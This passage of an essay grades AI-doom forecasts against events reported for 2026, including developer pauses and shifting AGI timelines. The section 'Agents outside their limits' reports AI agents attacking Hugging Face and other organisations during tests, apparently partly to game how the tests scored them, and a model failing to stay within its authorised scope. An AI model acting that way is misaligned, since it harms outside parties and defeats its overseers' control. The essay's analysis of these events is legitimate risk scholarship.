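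Theft could shorten that wait. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model, if a company soon builds a superhuman AI researcher. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2021 worry about intelligence services, but it is also a forecast, so it isn't evidence that he was right.

Companies have adopted at least part of the secrecy he asked for. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company censored METR's report partly because the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive, so the decision does not show that Anthropic would keep a discovery secret when doing so would hurt the company.

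### Agents outside their limits

Developers' tests of alignment have given encouraging results. In Anthropic's audits, for example, the models from late 2025 behaved much better than those from earlier that year. But in 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things nobody had authorised. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

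The good audit results and the reports of harmful incidents can both be accurate. Audits mostly test for known faults in situations the testers set up, whereas the agents caused harm during long, difficult tasks with access to many tools. The incidents fit the pessimists' claim that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

They are much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting hidden goals, which the case for extinction usually assumes. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. A system that cheats to do well on its task can be very dangerous, but that does not mean it would wait years for a chance to seize power.

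The attacks of 2026 count against Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast that there would be no warning shots if dangerously capable systems arrived by 2035. Carlsmith expected some no matter how early such systems arrived. The attacks were harmful but survivable, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by calling for a slowdown. If AGI arrives in the next few years, Carlsmith will have been right that people got a warning first, though Kokotajlo could still be right that they had too little time to act on it.

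### Whether developers hold back

OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September, after further incidents, it paused work on its most capable models more broadly. Anthropic suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, DeepMind's managers carried on after a warning. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model counts somewhat against that scenario, although OpenAI had a clearer warning because the model had visibly failed tests.

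The pauses don't refute his view of cooperation, because in the preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he was pessimistic mainly about the period after the technology spread beyond the leading developers. A pause would count heavily against him only if it lasted longer than the leading company's head start. A company that is a month or two ahead can stop for two weeks and keep its lead, but if it stops for six months, it has to trust its competitors or accept falling behind. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra also mostly moved experiments to other models rather than stopping them.

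In September, Amodei called for every leading AI company to slow down, a much bigger request than a short pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's own models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Anthropic finished training its latest unreleased model in September or October. This does not show that Amodei was insincere, because he had asked for a joint slowdown and most of the year of progress that METR measured came before his essay. But deciding not to start a training run would be much stronger evidence of a company's restraint than supporting a slowdown.

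According to MIRI's index of the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky also predicted that governments would not prepare for AI's effects, coordinate around them or otherwise deal with them competently. Trump's opposition to a slowdown fits this prediction, as does his administration's policy of encouraging AI companies to police themselves, which ETV Bharat describes. But the prediction is too vague to score properly, because a pessimist could still call a government's response incompetent after it had signed an agreement, written a law and prepared for an emergency.

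### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Yudkowsky's claim is about the first critical try, and he did not predict that everyone would be dead by 2026. People sometimes answer pessimists by pointing out that everyone is still alive, but this does not count against his claim, because both he and his critics expected people to survive until that try.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about whether the pessimists are right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pessimist gives the first critical try a 95% chance of killing everyone, an optimist gives it a 10% chance, and a third person thinks the two are equally likely to be right. Survival should change the third person's mind only if that try may already have happened.

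| Chance that a critical try has already happened | Chance of survival so far, if the pessimist is right | Chance of survival so far, if the optimist is right | Belief in the pessimist's view after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 49.6% |
| 80% | 24% | 92% | 21% |

In the last row, survival would be strong evidence against the pessimist. Few people think the world has reached that point, and if the pessimist is right, no one will survive to record the result.

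Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to arrange a bet, but they found no clean example of an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky did name some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. One was the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, which would take growth of about 19% a year. Others were a company spending $10 trillion on training one model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year.

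Christiano was happy to bet on the economy but had trouble defining how Yudkowsky could win. He suggested paying Yudkowsky if growth jumped to 50% in one year after being less than 10% the year before, but complained that the money would arrive only just before the end. Still, if the economy doubled in four years and people remained in control, Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden transition would look much less likely.

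### What critics can fairly ask

Critics can't reasonably demand that somebody test the pessimists' prediction by building an AI that would be catastrophic if misaligned, but they can object if pessimists treat every result as support. A pessimist may say that a well-behaved model is too weak to be dangerous or is hiding its goals, and that a badly behaved one shows alignment is failing. Each explanation could be true, but good and bad behavior can't both be evidence for pessimism.

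Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, sees an even chance of a serious incident in the coming year, and would raise the estimate to 95% if one happened. A year without an incident must then lower the estimate to 85%, because the two equally likely estimates must average to the current 90%. Anyone who plans to raise their estimate after an incident but leave it unchanged without one is being inconsistent.

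Pessimists could also turn their claims about training into predictions. If competence carries over to new situations and restraint does not, a more capable version of a model should break more of the rules that developers taught the weaker version, unless developers retrain it. Researchers can measure this before any system is able to kill everyone. A pessimist who instead expects safeguards to hold until they suddenly fail should say roughly how capable systems will be when that happens. If systems pass that level and the safeguards still hold, the pessimist should become less confident.

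Optimists should also say what evidence would count against their view. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that people can grade forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. An optimist who relies on good audits should therefore say which failures the audits ought to have caught, and how many surprises like those of 2026 would show that the audits don't work.

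### When a named year passes

In January 2026, the Croatian news site tportal ran an article headlined *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, or "AI apocalypse postponed?". It reported that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then moved the deadline. In fact, *AI 2027* has AI killing humanity in 2030, and only in one of its two endings. Kokotajlo had said that the authors' timelines already extended past 2027 when they published it. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported to business readers that the authors had pushed AGI's likely arrival back to between 2029 and 2032.

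By then the forecast dates were already moving earlier. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. They moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, and in November they said the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all.

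The format of *AI 2027* made such misreadings more likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that a detailed story is easier to criticise and build on than a vague one, but that almost every added detail makes it less likely to come true. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. A story that uses only the most likely event for each month would leave it out and be too calm. If the writers include it, critics can mock them for that particular event. Lifland said they wrote a second ending partly so that readers would not think them more certain of disaster than they were.

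A forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027 also gives a 75% chance that it won't happen that year. If it doesn't, people who treat the forecast as a failed prediction may also stop listening to the argument that alignment is hard, even though that argument doesn't depend on the date.

If 2027 is uneventful, the AI Futures Project's November forecast will have been wrong. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the project could easily blame a miss on the pauses of 2026, even though a two-week pause would not excuse a two-year error. It could prevent this dispute by stating now how much delay it would attribute to a slowdown of a given length.
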